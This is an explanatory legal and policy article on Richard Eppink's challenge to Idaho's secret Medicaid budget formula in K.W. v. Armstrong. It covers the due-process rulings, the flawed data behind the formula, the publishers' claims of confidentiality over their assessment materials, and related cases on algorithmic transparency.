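# Richard Eppink on algorithmic transparency, trade secrets and government AI procurement

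## Who is Richard Eppink, and what did Idaho call a trade secret?

Richard Eppink, who goes by Ritchie, is a civil rights lawyer in Boise, Idaho. He argues that when a government agency uses a formula or software to decide something about a person, that person has a right to know how it works, and that neither the agency nor a company that supplied part of the system may withhold this information by calling it secret. He put this most absolutely in a written statement for the US Senate, *Testimony of Ritchie Eppink* (2023), where he wrote that private interests in trade secrets or proprietary methods "can never be allowed to trump individual due process rights."

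The argument grew out of one lawsuit, *K.W. v. Armstrong*, in which adults with developmental disabilities challenged sudden cuts to their Medicaid support. K.W. are the lead plaintiff's initials. Richard Armstrong directed the Idaho Department of Health and Welfare (the Department), which runs the state's Medicaid program. The plaintiffs filed on 18 January 2012, according to the ACLU of Idaho's case page, *K.W. v. Armstrong*. Eppink has worked on the case at three workplaces.

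After a Fulbright fellowship studying how to teach communities about their legal rights, Eppink held the title of Justice Architect at Idaho Legal Aid Services, a federally funded program that provides lawyers in civil cases. Eppink moved to the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Idaho in May 2012, according to its staff biography *Richard Alan Eppink*, and went on to spend nine years as its legal director. By 2023 Eppink practised mainly at Wrest Collective, a nonprofit Boise law firm that Eppink co-founded and that charges sliding-scale fees. Eppink also remained "Of Counsel" to the ACLU of Idaho, a looser tie than a staff post.

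Eppink testified before the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs on 16 May 2023. The committee's hearing page, *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2023), also lists the chief data scientist of the Government Accountability Office, two academics and a writer as witnesses. According to the ACLU of Idaho's press release, *First-ever ACLU congressional testimony on artificial intelligence*, the committee invited Eppink because of the Idaho case, and nobody from the ACLU had testified to Congress about artificial intelligence before. The system in that case was an Excel spreadsheet, which Eppink acknowledged was rudimentary. Eppink told the senators that if formulas this simple could raise so many constitutional problems, agencies using more complex systems would need safeguards even more.

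### From an assessment to a dollar limit

Medicaid is the American public health program for people with low incomes. Federal and state governments fund it together, and each state runs its own version. Idaho's version includes a program for adults whose disabilities would qualify them for care in an institution but who choose to live at home or in the community, which usually costs the state less. The program pays for services such as developmental therapy, adult day care, job coaching and, for some people, round-the-clock staff. About 3,600 people took part in early 2012.

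Each participant has a yearly "budget", which is the most the Department will reimburse the people and firms who provide that participant's services. The participant never receives the money.

One of Eppink's clients subject to the ceiling was a 40-year-old man whom the lawyers called Matthew S. He had a moderate to severe intellectual disability and had lived in a certified family home since 1996. His budget for 2011 was $52,677.91, according to the plaintiffs' pleading, ACLU of Idaho's *Amended Consolidated Class Action Complaint* (2014). The money paid for adult day care and developmental therapy.

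Every year, an assessor working for a Department contractor met each participant, along with a guardian or relative who could answer questions, and reviewed the medical records. Judge B. Lynn Winmill, who has presided over the case from the start, described the next steps in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2014). The assessor filled in by hand the Inventory of Individual Needs, a form of about six pages written by Department staff. It had boxes for items such as vision, mobility, medication, feeding and living situation. For toileting, the choices ranged from "independent" through "supervision" and "assistance" to "total support". The assessor also completed the Scales of Independent Behavior-Revised (SIB-R), an assessment that a private company publishes, and its scores also went into the calculation.

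The assessor then typed the results into a copy of the spreadsheet, which looked like another form on the screen. Eppink told the Senate that the formulas were in hidden cells.

Those cells did addition and subtraction. The budget tool started with a fixed sum, the "constant", and raised or lowered it for each answer that counted. For a plaintiff with the initials K.C., the constant for 2011–2012 was $24,476.75. Entering her age subtracted $3,190.68, and entering her living situation added $8,881.87, which brought the running total to $30,167.94. After further adjustments, the tool reached her "Assigned Budget Amount", which the software then exported into a notice for the participant.

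Eppink later learned where adjustments like the $3,190.68 came from through the sworn testimony of the employee who devised the formulas. The employee had used statistical software to predict what participants would spend, based on their assessment results and past spending. The dollar amount attached to an answer was therefore a statistical estimate, not a price for the care Matthew S. needed. A budget could also fall when nothing about the person had changed, because the Department could re-run its statistics and change the amounts. Department witnesses acknowledged that the sudden drops had followed such a revision.

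Matthew S.'s budget for 2012 was $34,059.11, a cut of $18,618.80, or 35 percent. His notice gave no reason for the cut. The Department's contracted assessor had written that with fewer services he would become less independent or lose skills.

In principle he could appeal. The notices told participants that they could do so if they believed the Department had calculated the amount incorrectly. But before the lawsuit, the plaintiffs alleged, a participant who appealed could find out only what had gone into the spreadsheet and what had come out. Another plaintiff, Breann Mullic, did get a telephone hearing. The hearing officer decided that he or she had no authority to review the method, and that if the Department had entered the right information, the result was the budget. The Department had also repealed, from July 2011, a "reconsideration" procedure in which a team of people looked again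 at a disputed budget. In their complaint the plaintiffs compared the method to a black box, "no different than a hat from which IDHW magically pulls dollar figures." (IDHW is the Department.)

### "Trade secret"

People around Idaho had been calling about cuts of 20 or 30 percent, so Eppink first wrote a letter asking how the state turned assessment results into dollars. Eppink assumed the state would explain, and later described that assumption as naive. The Department's attorneys replied that the system was a trade secret.

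A trade secret is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. It usually belongs to a business, as with a recipe, a manufacturing process or a customer list. A proprietary claim is broader and covers any attempt to control access to material by claiming to own it, whether through trade secrecy, copyright or a contract.

The Department was an odd party to make the first of these claims. It had developed the formulas in-house, so it had no vendor's investment to protect and no license that barred disclosure. The formulas also had no obvious commercial value, since no rival was competing to run Idaho's Medicaid program. A private publisher would object to disclosure of its materials later in the case, but this first refusal came from the agency itself.

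Eppink counted thirteen people who joined the suit, while the Associated Press counted twelve. In their original complaint, quoted in Courthouse News' *What's the Big Secret?*, the plaintiffs asked the court to stop the cuts and to make the Department disclose its method and submit it to the state legislature for approval.

Boone reported in the February 2012 Associated Press story *H&W claims 'trade secret,' won't tell disabled patients why their benefits were cut* that the Department had at first also cited Idaho's public records law as a reason not to release the formula. After the suit began, the Department backed away from that argument and offered to let Eppink's clients see everything used to set their budgets if they signed a confidentiality agreement. They refused. Signing would have given them their own numbers but left thousands of other participants, whose budgets came from the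 same spreadsheet, no better informed.

### The legal grounds

The plaintiffs relied on the Constitution and on the Medicaid Act, the federal statute behind the program.

Due process is the constitutional rule that government must give fair notice and a fair hearing before it takes away something the law protects. This includes Medicaid benefits. In 2015, the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the region, held in this same case that the plaintiffs had a property interest in theirs. How much procedure a person must get depends on a balancing test from the Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), which Winmill set out in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). A judge weighs the private interest at stake, the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake along with the likely value of extra safeguards, and the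 government's interest, including cost. An earlier Supreme Court case, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), adds that the notice must detail the reasons so that the person can dispute them.

A secret formula is hard to reconcile with these rules. Matthew S.'s guardian might notice that the assessor had ticked the wrong box, but without the formula could not tell whether the spreadsheet gave the correct box a sensible value.

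The plaintiffs made two arguments under the Medicaid Act. The first was that federal Medicaid regulations require a notice to state the reasons for a cut. The second relied on a provision requiring a state's method for setting individual budgets to be "open to public inspection." The second argument is the most directly about secrecy, but the provision is in a part of the Act about self-directed personal assistance, which was one option within Idaho's program.

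### How the formulas came out

In an interview for *Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence Decisionmaking Highlighted In Idaho ACLU Case* (Stanley, 2017), Eppink recalled that the judge ruled from the bench within a couple of weeks. According to Eppink, the judge ruled that cutting someone's care by $20,000 for a secret reason was "a blatant due process violation", and also ruled on Medicaid Act grounds.

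The written orders are more restrained. On 3 February 2012, sixteen days after the filing, Winmill issued the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Temporary Restraining Order* (2012). He halted the cuts and restored the earlier level of services because he found that the plaintiffs would probably succeed in showing that the Department's notices and hearings did not meet the requirements of the Medicaid Act and the Fourteenth Amendment, which requires states to provide due process. He did not mention trade secrets. He left the remaining issues for a further order and gave the two sides until 8 February to agree on them.

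The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Preliminary Injunction* of 12 March 2012 gave access to the spreadsheet, a little under eight weeks into the case. Winmill entered it because both sides had agreed to its terms, and for the reasons in the February order. Either side could still argue any of the issues later. Eppink may well be remembering remarks at the February hearing, or an order that came between the two. In March Winmill called the February order the "first" restraining order, which suggests there was a second. But going by these two orders, the Department gave up its secrecy claim by agreement, and Winmill never had to decide in writing whether a Medicaid formula can be a trade secret.

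The injunction still gave participants broad access. Any participant who asked could inspect and copy the spreadsheets, unredacted and in electronic form, including the copies used to calculate their own budgets. The injunction lists seven versions of the budget tool dated between November 2007 and May 2011, along with statistical summaries and a training session for assessors. It also covers the data behind the statistics, once the Department had replaced names with anonymous identifiers, a task estimated to take at least 160 hours. Members of the public could get most of the general material through a public records request.

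In March 2014 Winmill extended these terms to the whole class, everyone who took part in the program or applied to it and went through the yearly assessment. He also rejected, for the second time, a notice the Department had drafted. The Department argued that the notice attached each person's answers from the current and previous years, so participants could compare them and work out what had changed. Winmill disagreed because some answers never entered the calculation, so a comparison could mislead, and because it was the Department's job to give its reasons first. He had written earlier in the case that "the law requires an explanation for any change," so an agency that disclosed all its formulas would still owe each person an explanation.

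### The 2016 declaration

The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Partial Declaratory Judgment* (2016) set out more lasting rights of access on 29 June 2016. A declaratory judgment is a court's formal statement of the parties' rights. This one followed a hearing on a partial settlement, so the Department had again agreed to terms before the judge signed.

Winmill declared that participants, applicants and their authorized representatives may inspect and copy the Department's "present, future and past" methods, models and tools for setting budgets. The right also covers the software, spreadsheets, reports, studies and data the Department relied on in developing them, and the training manuals and instructions it gives assessors. Participants may see the tools used for their own budgets. Separately, "any person" has the same right to inspect and copy these materials, without having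 to show a connection to the program. The Department may withhold only what would identify a participant or what a lawful privilege protects. Winmill also declared that two exemptions in the Idaho Public Records Act do not apply to this material, which removed much of the basis for the Department's original refusal.

The word "future" would matter later, when Idaho set out to replace the budget tool and chose another privately published assessment to feed it.

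Winmill excluded only the SIB-R materials (the interview book, the response booklet and the scoring software) from this general right. The judgment does not settle whether anyone may inspect or copy them, although three months earlier, in a contested ruling, he had ordered the Department to plan for limited access to them in appeals. He probably made the exception because of who owned the materials. The Department owned the formulas and could disclose them whenever it chose, but the SIB-R belonged to a publisher that wanted it kept confidential.

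## What did access to the formulas and data reveal?

Sometimes the formula alone is enough to expose a fault. In 2017 the advocacy group Disability Rights Oregon sued over sudden, unexplained cuts to disability support in the state. It discovered that officials had written a 30 percent reduction for everyone into the assessment tool (Richardson, Schultz and Southerland, *Litigating Algorithms 2019 US Report*, 2019).

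Once the Department handed over Idaho's spreadsheet, the plaintiffs could check every addition and subtraction, but they could not tell whether $3,190.68 was a reasonable amount to deduct from K.C.'s budget because of her age. To judge that amount, they needed the records it was based on and any tests of the results. This is why Eppink asks for data and test results as well as formulas.

### How the Department derived the amounts

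The constant and the adjustments together had the form of a linear regression, a standard way of predicting one quantity from several characteristics. To build one, a statistician gives software past records of each person's assessment answers and what Medicaid spent on that person. The software picks the constant and adjustments that bring the formula's predictions as close as possible to actual spending across all the records. A negative adjustment for a given age means that people of that age had cost less than others with similar answers.

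Even with perfect records, the method has a weakness because spending can differ from need. The Department used data from 2009 and 2010, when participants already had budget ceilings, so someone who needed more than the ceiling allowed would look in the data like someone who needed less.

### From 3,512 records to 733

Many of the records were flawed, as Winmill detailed in the March 2016 decision of the US District Court for the District of Idaho. The Department started with 3,512 participant records and threw out about 1,300 as plainly wrong. In 643 of the rest, the Medicaid number matched nothing in the Department's systems. Over 18 percent of what remained had incomplete or unbelievable entries, including a budget of $24 million for one person, and another 243 records had obviously incomplete totals for paid claims. The Department loaded 998 records into its software, which could use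 only 733. The Department did not find out at the time why the other 265 had failed. A later analysis showed that they lacked crucial answers from the Inventory of Individual Needs, a form Department staff had written.

In *AI in Government*, his written statement to the Senate, Eppink (2023) said that more than two thirds of the records were bad. The counts support this, since about 72 percent had been discarded before the software ran and 79 percent by the end. Winmill gave a lower figure, 66 percent of the original sample, which does not match his own counts. He probably calculated it from the roughly 2,200 records left after the first discard.

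The Department replied that the final sample was still statistically significant. A sample of 733 can support a fair estimate if the surviving records resemble the lost ones. Winmill thought that so many known errors suggested unknown ones and poor quality control. There was also direct evidence that the surviving records were not typical. Derrick Snow, the Department's principal research analyst, found that Region 3, the area around Caldwell, had fewer records in the data than its size warranted. Snow called this a "substantial difference" and attributed it to a change in how the region kept its database.

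Eppink told the senators that the gap had biased how the system operated, which goes further than the ruling. Such bias is plausible if needs or costs in Region 3 differed from those elsewhere, but Winmill made no finding about whether budgets there were too high or too low.

Eppink is also the source for the claim that the Department never validated its own questionnaire, which Winmill did not rule on. Validating a questionnaire means checking that its results track what it is meant to measure, in this case how much support a person needs. According to Eppink, staff had "just brainstormed" the questions, and the Department had done nothing to ensure that two assessors would score the same person alike or that one assessor would score consistently over time. The same person would get a different budget if one assessor ticked "supervision" for toileting and another ticked "assistance".

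### Fifteen percent of 4,000 people

The Department had never checked how many people had insufficient budgets, but two employees gave estimates. Program manager Jean Christensen stated that about 15 percent of participants might need more than the budget tool calculated, and Snow put the figure at up to 10 percent. Winmill adopted a range of 10 to 15 percent, so the "about 15%" in Eppink's testimony is the upper end. For the class of about 4,000 people that Stanley reported in 2017, that range is 400 to 600 people.

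The Department argued in its defense that the average participant used less than the authorized budget. Winmill answered that this could be true while hundreds of people went without needed care. The Department's measure was even less suited to the question than his answer suggested, because unspent money cannot fall below zero. Suppose 3,400 people each leave $1,000 unspent and the other 600 use every dollar and still lack care. The average unspent amount is $850 whether those 600 people are short by $500 each or by $20,000 each.

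Eppink also says that staff raised more than 60 percent of the automated budgets they reviewed, which matches the 62 percent in the decision. That figure covers only disputed budgets reviewed under the old reconsideration procedure, so it does not mean that 62 percent of all budgets were too low. The procedure ended in July 2011, so many of the reviews probably concerned earlier versions of the budget tool.

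Regular testing might have caught this. The Department knew it needed to recalculate the tool every year but did not. It had never checked whether the current version was cutting budgets arbitrarily. Christensen said staff had looked into complaints, but conceded that this was not "a real good process" for judging outcomes. She explained that the Department had always intended to test the tool but had stopped on legal advice once the lawsuit began. That may explain the lack of testing after January 2012, but the Department had already been using automated budgets for several years by then.

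### Why appeals did not rescue the tool

A tool that gives one person in seven or ten too small a budget might still be lawful if people could easily get the mistake corrected, so Winmill looked closely at appeals. One of two program managers reviewed each appeal first and could raise a budget only if the participant's "health and safety" required it. The phrase came from a 2011 state law, but neither the law nor the Department had defined it. Christensen applied her own judgment. If she refused an increase, the participant was told the result but not the reason.

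Participants also had to put together a case. Penny Klossner, a service coordinator, described spending hours collecting medical documents and persuading providers to testify, followed by hearings of two to four hours. None of her clients could have managed this without help, and most could not read the notice. Almost 39 percent of participants had no legal guardian or conservator. Of these, 859 people, about a fifth of all participants, did not live with a close relative either. (Winmill described the 859 as 21 percent of those without a guardian, but the number fits only as a share of all participants.) The Department had once paid service coordinators to advocate for participants' unmet needs, but dropped that from its rules in 2009. When a lawyer asked how the Department made sure that appeals got filed for people who had nobody to volunteer, Christensen answered, "I'm not aware that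 we do anything."

Winmill held that the budget tool's unreliability "arbitrarily deprives participants of their property rights" and so violated due process. "Arbitrarily" is a fair description, since a person could lose thousands of dollars because of which other people's records remained after the data was cleaned. He ordered the Department to plan for a better tool with regular tests, a written health and safety standard, and a committed helper for each participant who appealed. He said he was not requiring perfection.

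Eppink told Stanley that, in addition to the bad data, the plaintiffs' experts had found fundamental flaws in the formula's structure. Snow and an expert for the plaintiffs disagreed about how to correct the tool, and Winmill left that part of the plaintiffs' case undecided.

### What nobody could explain

The plaintiffs received the formulas in March 2012, but the ruling came four years later. Part of the delay came from the Department's documentation, which Eppink called cursory and which did not explain how the system worked. So the lawyers questioned officials under oath, including the employee who had devised the formulas, the head of the developmental disabilities bureau and the supervisor of assessments. None could say why the revised model had cut some budgets so severely. Each said a colleague would know, and Eppink told Stanley that "eventually everybody was pointing around in a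 circle."

This is opposing counsel's description, and Winmill did not repeat it. His decision draws on detailed testimony from Snow about how the Department had cleaned the records, so at least one official understood that stage well. But the Department had never worked out why a particular person's budget had dropped, so no disclosure order could have produced that explanation. Eppink thought officials had trusted the result because it came from a computer, and that each had assumed somebody else understood it. He did not think they had been hiding a tool they knew to be bad.

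The plaintiffs had to work out for themselves what the formulas and data showed. They hired a statistician, a specialist in how Medicaid programs allocate money and an expert on developmental disability. In 2017 Eppink put the cost at "probably $50,000", and in 2023 he put it at "over $40 thousand". The lawyers and paralegals spent more than 2,000 hours on the whole case up to the settlement, including their study of the tool. In March 2016 Winmill awarded the plaintiffs $400,234.26 in legal fees. He refused the Department's request to leave out fees for investigating the budget tool because that work had been crucial to the winning arguments.

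These sums are prohibitive compared with what one person stands to lose. Matthew S. stood to lose $18,618.80 in 2012, less than half the cost of the experts alone. But for an agency testing its own tool before using it, $50,000 spread across 4,000 people is only $12.50 each. Eppink doubted that agencies would spend even that unless lawsuits made neglect more expensive.

### Testing the replacement before launch

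The US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Class Action Settlement Agreement* (2016) required the Department to check its new budget model before using it and to test it regularly afterwards, following a court-approved plan.

The model it developed based each person's budget on a list of services rather than a statistical prediction of their spending. The US District Court for the District of Idaho explained in August 2023 that the Department planned to assign each participant a support level, based mainly on the SIS-A, another privately published assessment. It would use that level and the person's chosen living arrangement to look up the services, and the hours of each, that someone in that position would be likely to use. It would then multiply the hours by the payment rates to get the budget. A reviewer can test a budget like this quite directly by judging whether the listed services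 would be enough for a real participant.

Eppink told the Senate that, in early results for one group, the new budgets would meet the needs of 23 percent of people only "somewhat" and of another 23 percent "not at all". The figures probably come from the Pre-Implementation Review Report, which ACLU of Idaho's *Important Documents* lists as an account of whether the new tool was working and how to make it fair. Eppink did not name the group or give its size, which matters because 23 percent could be three people in a group of 13 or 92 in a group of 400.

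Still, it is useful to know before anyone loses care that nearly half of any group would get too little. Results broken down by group can also reveal a shortfall that an average for the whole program would hide, and they show designers which list of services to revise. Testing after launch is still needed to find out whether assessors score consistently once money depends on their scores, and whether appeals correct the errors that remain.

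Idaho never got that far. The two sides did not agree on a testing plan, though Winmill pointed out in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's *Memorandum Decision & Order* (2025) that the Department could have asked the court to approve its version anyway. By then the Department could no longer use the SIS-A and had to choose a new tool. In January 2026 it was "back to square one", according to the Idaho Legislature's *Residential Habilitation Budget Reduction Option Overview* (2026). The 23 percent figures remain forecasts because no one used the system they describe.

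### From a spreadsheet to a learned model

Eppink uses the case of a basic spreadsheet to argue that complex AI needs safeguards, and much of the argument holds up. Faulty records, a lopsided sample, an unvalidated form and a weak appeals process would damage any system the same agency built from the same data, however sophisticated the software.

A complex system built by a specialist firm with clean data could well make fewer mistakes than Idaho's in-house formulas. Richardson and colleagues reported that, at a 2019 workshop, Eppink said Idaho's automated decisions had sometimes overcome the bias of human decision makers and sometimes reinforced it, and had raised some people's benefits while slashing others'. The better reason for urgency is that faults are harder to find in a complex system. In Idaho, the plaintiffs' experts could start from a dollar amount in a cell and work back to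 the 733 records behind it.

With many newer systems, access to the formulas and data would not explain a result. In *Position*, a machine learning conference paper that discusses the Idaho case, Rane (2025) contrasts regression with neural networks, which learn their own internal calculations from data. In a regression, each input has a coefficient that a person can inspect. Once a neural network is even a few layers deep, it is difficult to say conclusively why it produced a given result, and Rane argues that even the developers of the largest models cannot say. Publishing such a model in full would give Matthew S.'s guardian a very large file of numbers but would not explain the cut.

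This is a serious objection to relying on disclosure of code, but a weaker one to Eppink's position, which also covers training data and all test results. Without understanding a model's inner workings, testers can run several thousand past assessments through it, compare the budgets with independent judgments of what each person needs, and break down the errors by region or disability. They can also change a single answer and see how much the budget changes. Such tests could have found Idaho's 400 to 600 inadequate budgets without anyone examining hidden cells.

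Testing becomes more important as models become harder to read, but it is not enough on its own. For simpler models, Rane suggests legally enforced minimums for accuracy and similar measures, with the results made public. But if the rule were that 85 percent of budgets must be adequate, the old budget tool would have passed by the Department's own estimates, while leaving as many as 600 people with too little money. Participants also cannot tell from an error rate whether their own budgets are wrong.

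Rane concludes that AI in its current form should not make decisions that are subject to due process. Eppink is less categorical and wants agencies to set standards for whether to automate a decision. But Rane's argument about notice is hard to rebut. Winmill required the Department to tell people why their budgets had fallen, and an agency using a model that nobody can interpret could not write that explanation, even if the model had performed well in tests.

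## Can a publisher keep its assessment materials from the people assessed?

The publisher that wanted the SIB-R kept confidential was Houghton Mifflin Harcourt, which had developed the assessment and held the copyright.

For each participant, an assessor filled in a SIB-R booklet of about 20 pages. Thirteen pages listed everyday tasks, such as "asks for food to be passed," and the assessor judged how well the person could do each one. The assessor gave each page a point score, copied the scores onto a worksheet and used them to calculate an equivalent age. Another four pages covered harmful or destructive behavior and were scored separately. Both results went into the budget tool, and a difference of a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

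The Department let participants look at particular questions and answers but not copy them, and it barred the booklet from appeal hearings. So a guardian who found an addition error could describe it to the hearing officer but not show the page.

### Balancing a copyright against a budget

Winmill ruled on this ban in the March 2016 decision of the US District Court for the District of Idaho that also found the budget tool unreliable. He applied the *Mathews v. Eldridge* test, starting with the private interest at stake. Nobody disputed that a cut in Medicaid benefits affects a substantial private interest, and the SIB-R scores helped determine both a person's budget and the services available.

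Winmill then considered the risk of error and how access to the booklet would affect it. An assessor could copy a score wrongly, add up a column incorrectly or misjudge what the person could do. A participant who had the booklet could point to the line in question and cross-examine the assessor about it. He thought proving a mistake would be impossible without the booklet, and the Department did not argue otherwise.

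On the government's side of the balance, the Department relied on a statement from Tracy Boney, a Houghton Mifflin Harcourt vice president. She said that copying would cause the company substantial economic loss and that confidentiality prevented "teaching to the test," in which people prepare for questions they already know. These were the publisher's interests more than the Department's, but Winmill weighed them anyway. The concern about preparation has some force because participants are assessed every year. But a ban on copying did little to prevent such preparation, since the Department already let participants read the questions.

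Winmill found that the risk of wrongly taking someone's benefits outweighed the harm to the publisher, and that the ban violated due process. He also thought the Department could reduce or perhaps eliminate the harm to the publisher. A protective order in each case could limit what people may do with the booklet. The Department could also release only the pages a participant needed, typically the scoring pages and worksheets.

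The settlement agreement put a version of this into practice. Participants could request their completed booklets and screenshots of the ratings the assessor had typed into the software. They first had to sign a form that warned them about copyright and gave a budget appeal as an example of a permitted use. This gave participants the evidence they needed while letting the publisher keep its copyright. But the arrangement covered the record of a person's own answers and did not settle what would happen if a publisher refused to release the instructions that assessors follow.

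### The SIS-A manual

That problem came up with the SIS-A, the assessment the Department chose for its replacement system. Its publisher, AAIDD, had a contract with Liberty Healthcare, which supplied Idaho's assessors.

In a SIS-A interview, the assessor and the participant discuss 49 items. Each item gets three ratings from 0 to 4, for the type of support the participant needs, how often they need it and how much time it takes in a typical day. The participant receives a copy of the rating standards, and the assessor tries to agree on each rating with them before moving on. The User's Manual contains the assessor's instructions for this process.

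Late in 2021, the plaintiffs' lawyers asked the Department to give class members access to the manual. The Department raised the request with AAIDD several times, and AAIDD refused each time. In January 2023 the Department's lawyers warned that sharing the manual with any participant who wanted it would probably make AAIDD end the contract immediately. The Department then asked the court to forbid the manual's release to class members.

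Winmill referred the dispute to Magistrate Judge Candy Dale. At a hearing on 6 April 2023, the plaintiffs' lawyers told her they wanted participants whose budgets had fallen to be able to request the manual, or the relevant parts of it, after signing a form like the one for the SIB-R. They said they were not asking for unlimited distribution, and participants would not get the manual before their interviews.

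Without waiting for a ruling, AAIDD notified Liberty on 27 April that it would not renew the contract, which expired on 30 June. The Department withdrew its request to the court the same day.

Less than three weeks later, Eppink testified to the Senate that AAIDD had pulled out rather than risk letting Medicaid recipients see a manual it sold on its website for $130. He wrote that when governments hire contractors who make proprietary claims, "private interests can hold constitutional rights hostage."

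AAIDD sold the manual openly for $130, which makes it a poor trade secret. AAIDD had a policy on who was qualified to buy it, but Dale noted that its website neither stopped other people from buying it nor made buyers certify their qualifications. The plaintiffs' lawyers already had a copy. AAIDD was therefore making a proprietary claim about who could use the manual and for what. A participant could perhaps have afforded a copy, but after the SIB-R dispute had no reason to assume that a hearing officer would allow it as evidence.

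On 23 May AAIDD's lawyer offered to renew the contract on the condition that only trained assessors use the manual and interview form, and only for purposes that AAIDD alone would decide. The Department revived its request to the court. After a second hearing in June, Dale told the Department to find out whether AAIDD would accept the plaintiffs' narrower proposal. The Department reported in July that AAIDD would not let participants have the manual "under any circumstances."

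### What the budget notice left out

The Department argued that AAIDD's refusal did not matter for due process, because participants would learn everything they needed from a new budget notice. This was much stronger than its argument for the old notices. The proposed notice would have listed every item in the interview, the person's raw ratings and the key to those ratings. It would also have explained how raw scores became standard scores, which services the budget assumed, how the Department had chosen them and what it paid for each. The plaintiffs said little about specific faults in this notice.

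But the notice did not tell participants how an assessor was supposed to arrive at a rating. For the SIS-A item "interacting with community members," for example, only the manual gives the primary and secondary considerations an assessor should take into account, as Dale explained in the US District Court for the District of Idaho's decision of 23 August 2023. A participant who receives a 1 for this item and thinks it should be a 3 can read in the notice what a 1 means, but she cannot tell whether the assessor overlooked something the manual said to consider, so she cannot ask about it at a hearing.

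The disagreement was about what a person is entitled to challenge. If people may challenge only the arithmetic and the facts, the notice was probably enough. But the Supreme Court held in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that people losing benefits must also be able to challenge the "misapplication of rules or policies to the facts of particular cases," which is very hard to do without reading the rules. Even if the assessor tries to reach agreement during the interview, a participant may agree to a rating without knowing what should have gone into it.

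The court heard AAIDD's reasons mostly from the Department. AAIDD was concerned about its ownership of the material and about standardization, which means that every assessor conducts and scores the interview the same way so that results are comparable. The Department added that unrestricted release before the new system was fully in place could invalidate the tool. Dale pointed out that nobody from AAIDD had testified, and she did not decide whether its concerns were legitimate. Even if they were, she wrote, they were no longer a sensible reason to restrict access once a participant had to decide whether and how to appeal.

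### What the 2023 decision required

Dale refused to approve a blanket ban on participants' access to the manual. She wrote that denying them any access to its information throughout the process, especially during appeals, "defies logic and is antithetical to principles of due process." She found that the manual, "either in whole or in part, may be required," particularly once a participant receives a notice that triggers the right to appeal.

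She encouraged both sides to work out a plan with AAIDD for conditional access to the manual when a cut raised concerns about how the assessor had done the assessment. She did not order the Department to publish the manual or send it to every class member. If the two sides could not work out a plan with AAIDD, they could agree on other safeguards. The plaintiffs had proposed providing independent, trained SIS-A assessors who had access to the manual and could help participants challenge their results and testify for them. This might have let AAIDD restrict the manual to trained assessors, though AAIDD would still have had to accept their using it against the original assessment.

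The Department suggested late on that participants could ask a different assessor to reassess them. Dale thought this would probably only postpone the problem. A second assessor might correct a careless first score, but a participant who disagreed with both scores still could not check either against the instructions.

The Due Process Clause restricts governments, and Dale was deciding what the Department could withhold while using the SIS-A to set budgets. She did not order AAIDD to do anything, so the ACLU of Idaho overstated the decision when it announced in a press release that she had ruled AAIDD's policy unconstitutional. In the same release, the ACLU said 20 states and the District of Columbia used the assessment. That may help explain why AAIDD was willing to lose Idaho, since an exception there could have encouraged people elsewhere to ask for the manual too.

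The Department tried to reopen the matter by arguing that Dale had lacked the authority to make a final ruling. Winmill, in the US District Court for the District of Idaho, rejected this argument on 3 March 2024. He held that the Department could not change its position after losing, because it had told Dale at the hearing that she could rule and that it wanted a final answer quickly. He also agreed with her analysis "across the board" and said he would adopt all of it even if he considered the question afresh.

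### Secret scores in Houston and Wisconsin

Eppink supported his argument to the Senate with a line from *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District*, a 2017 federal court decision in Texas. The school district had used scores from a private company, SAS Institute, in deciding which teachers to dismiss. The scores estimated each teacher's effect on students' test results. SAS treated its software and formulas as trade secrets, so teachers could not recalculate their scores to check for mistakes.

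The judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial, but the two sides settled first. In the passage Eppink quoted, the judge wrote that when an agency bases important decisions on secret algorithms that are incompatible with minimum due process, the remedy is to "overturn the policy, while leaving the trade secrets intact."

This supports Eppink's position more strongly against government agencies than against vendors. Under the Houston approach, SAS could keep its secret, but the school district would have to stop relying on it. Much the same happened in Idaho, where AAIDD kept control of its manual and the Department lost its new assessment.

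The Wisconsin Supreme Court was more tolerant of secrecy in *State v. Loomis* (2016). A judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering, among other things, his score from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk that someone will reoffend. Its developer would not disclose how the tool weighted the answers. Loomis argued that this prevented him from challenging the score's accuracy.

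The court upheld the sentence, reasoning that Loomis could check the answers and criminal records behind the score and that the sentencing judge had other grounds for the decision. It also ruled that a COMPAS score could not determine a sentence, and that judges had to receive written warnings about the tool, including that its owner kept the method of calculating scores secret.

*Loomis* is an awkward case for Eppink. Prison is at least as serious as a budget cut, and Loomis got roughly what the Department offered its participants, their answers and results but not everything needed to test how the answers led to the results. The best distinction is how much weight each decision maker gave the score. The Wisconsin court required judges to have independent reasons for a sentence. In Idaho, the SIS-A would have fed directly into the budget calculation, and a participant had to show that the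 result was wrong, so the assessor's instructions mattered more.

None of these rulings binds the courts in the other two states. They differ more on what due process requires than on whether a private interest can override it. The Wisconsin court found that the sentencing judge had respected Loomis's rights without full disclosure, not that a company's secrecy outweighed those rights. Even if every court accepted Eppink's rule that trade secrets can never override due process, judges would still have to decide how much a person needs to see.

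### Who should have foreseen the problem?

In his testimony, Eppink blamed the Department for choosing the SIS-A. He pointed out that a court had already ruled against secrecy, and that people with a stake in the program had made clear at a meeting that the new assessment must be transparent. Then, he wrote, "we learned that the Department had chosen another black box assessment instrument." He also accused the state of taking the publisher's side.

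The plaintiffs later made a similar charge when they asked Winmill to hold the Department in contempt for failing to finish the new system. They accused it of taking "big gambles," such as trying to push through a secret assessment. Winmill rejected this in a decision of 31 March 2025 (US District Court for the District of Idaho).

Winmill found that a working group had evaluated three assessments before the Department chose the SIS-A. The other two were the Inventory for Client and Agency Planning and interRAI, according to a memo from the Human Services Research Institute, a consultant on the project. The group included the plaintiffs' own lawyers from the ACLU of Idaho, as well as Disability Rights Idaho and state officials. Nobody seems to have anticipated a dispute over the manual, which began only when the plaintiffs' lawyers asked to see it. Winmill therefore thought the problem was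 more accurately described as unforeseen than as a gamble. He also found that the Department had been willing to share the manual and that AAIDD had refused.

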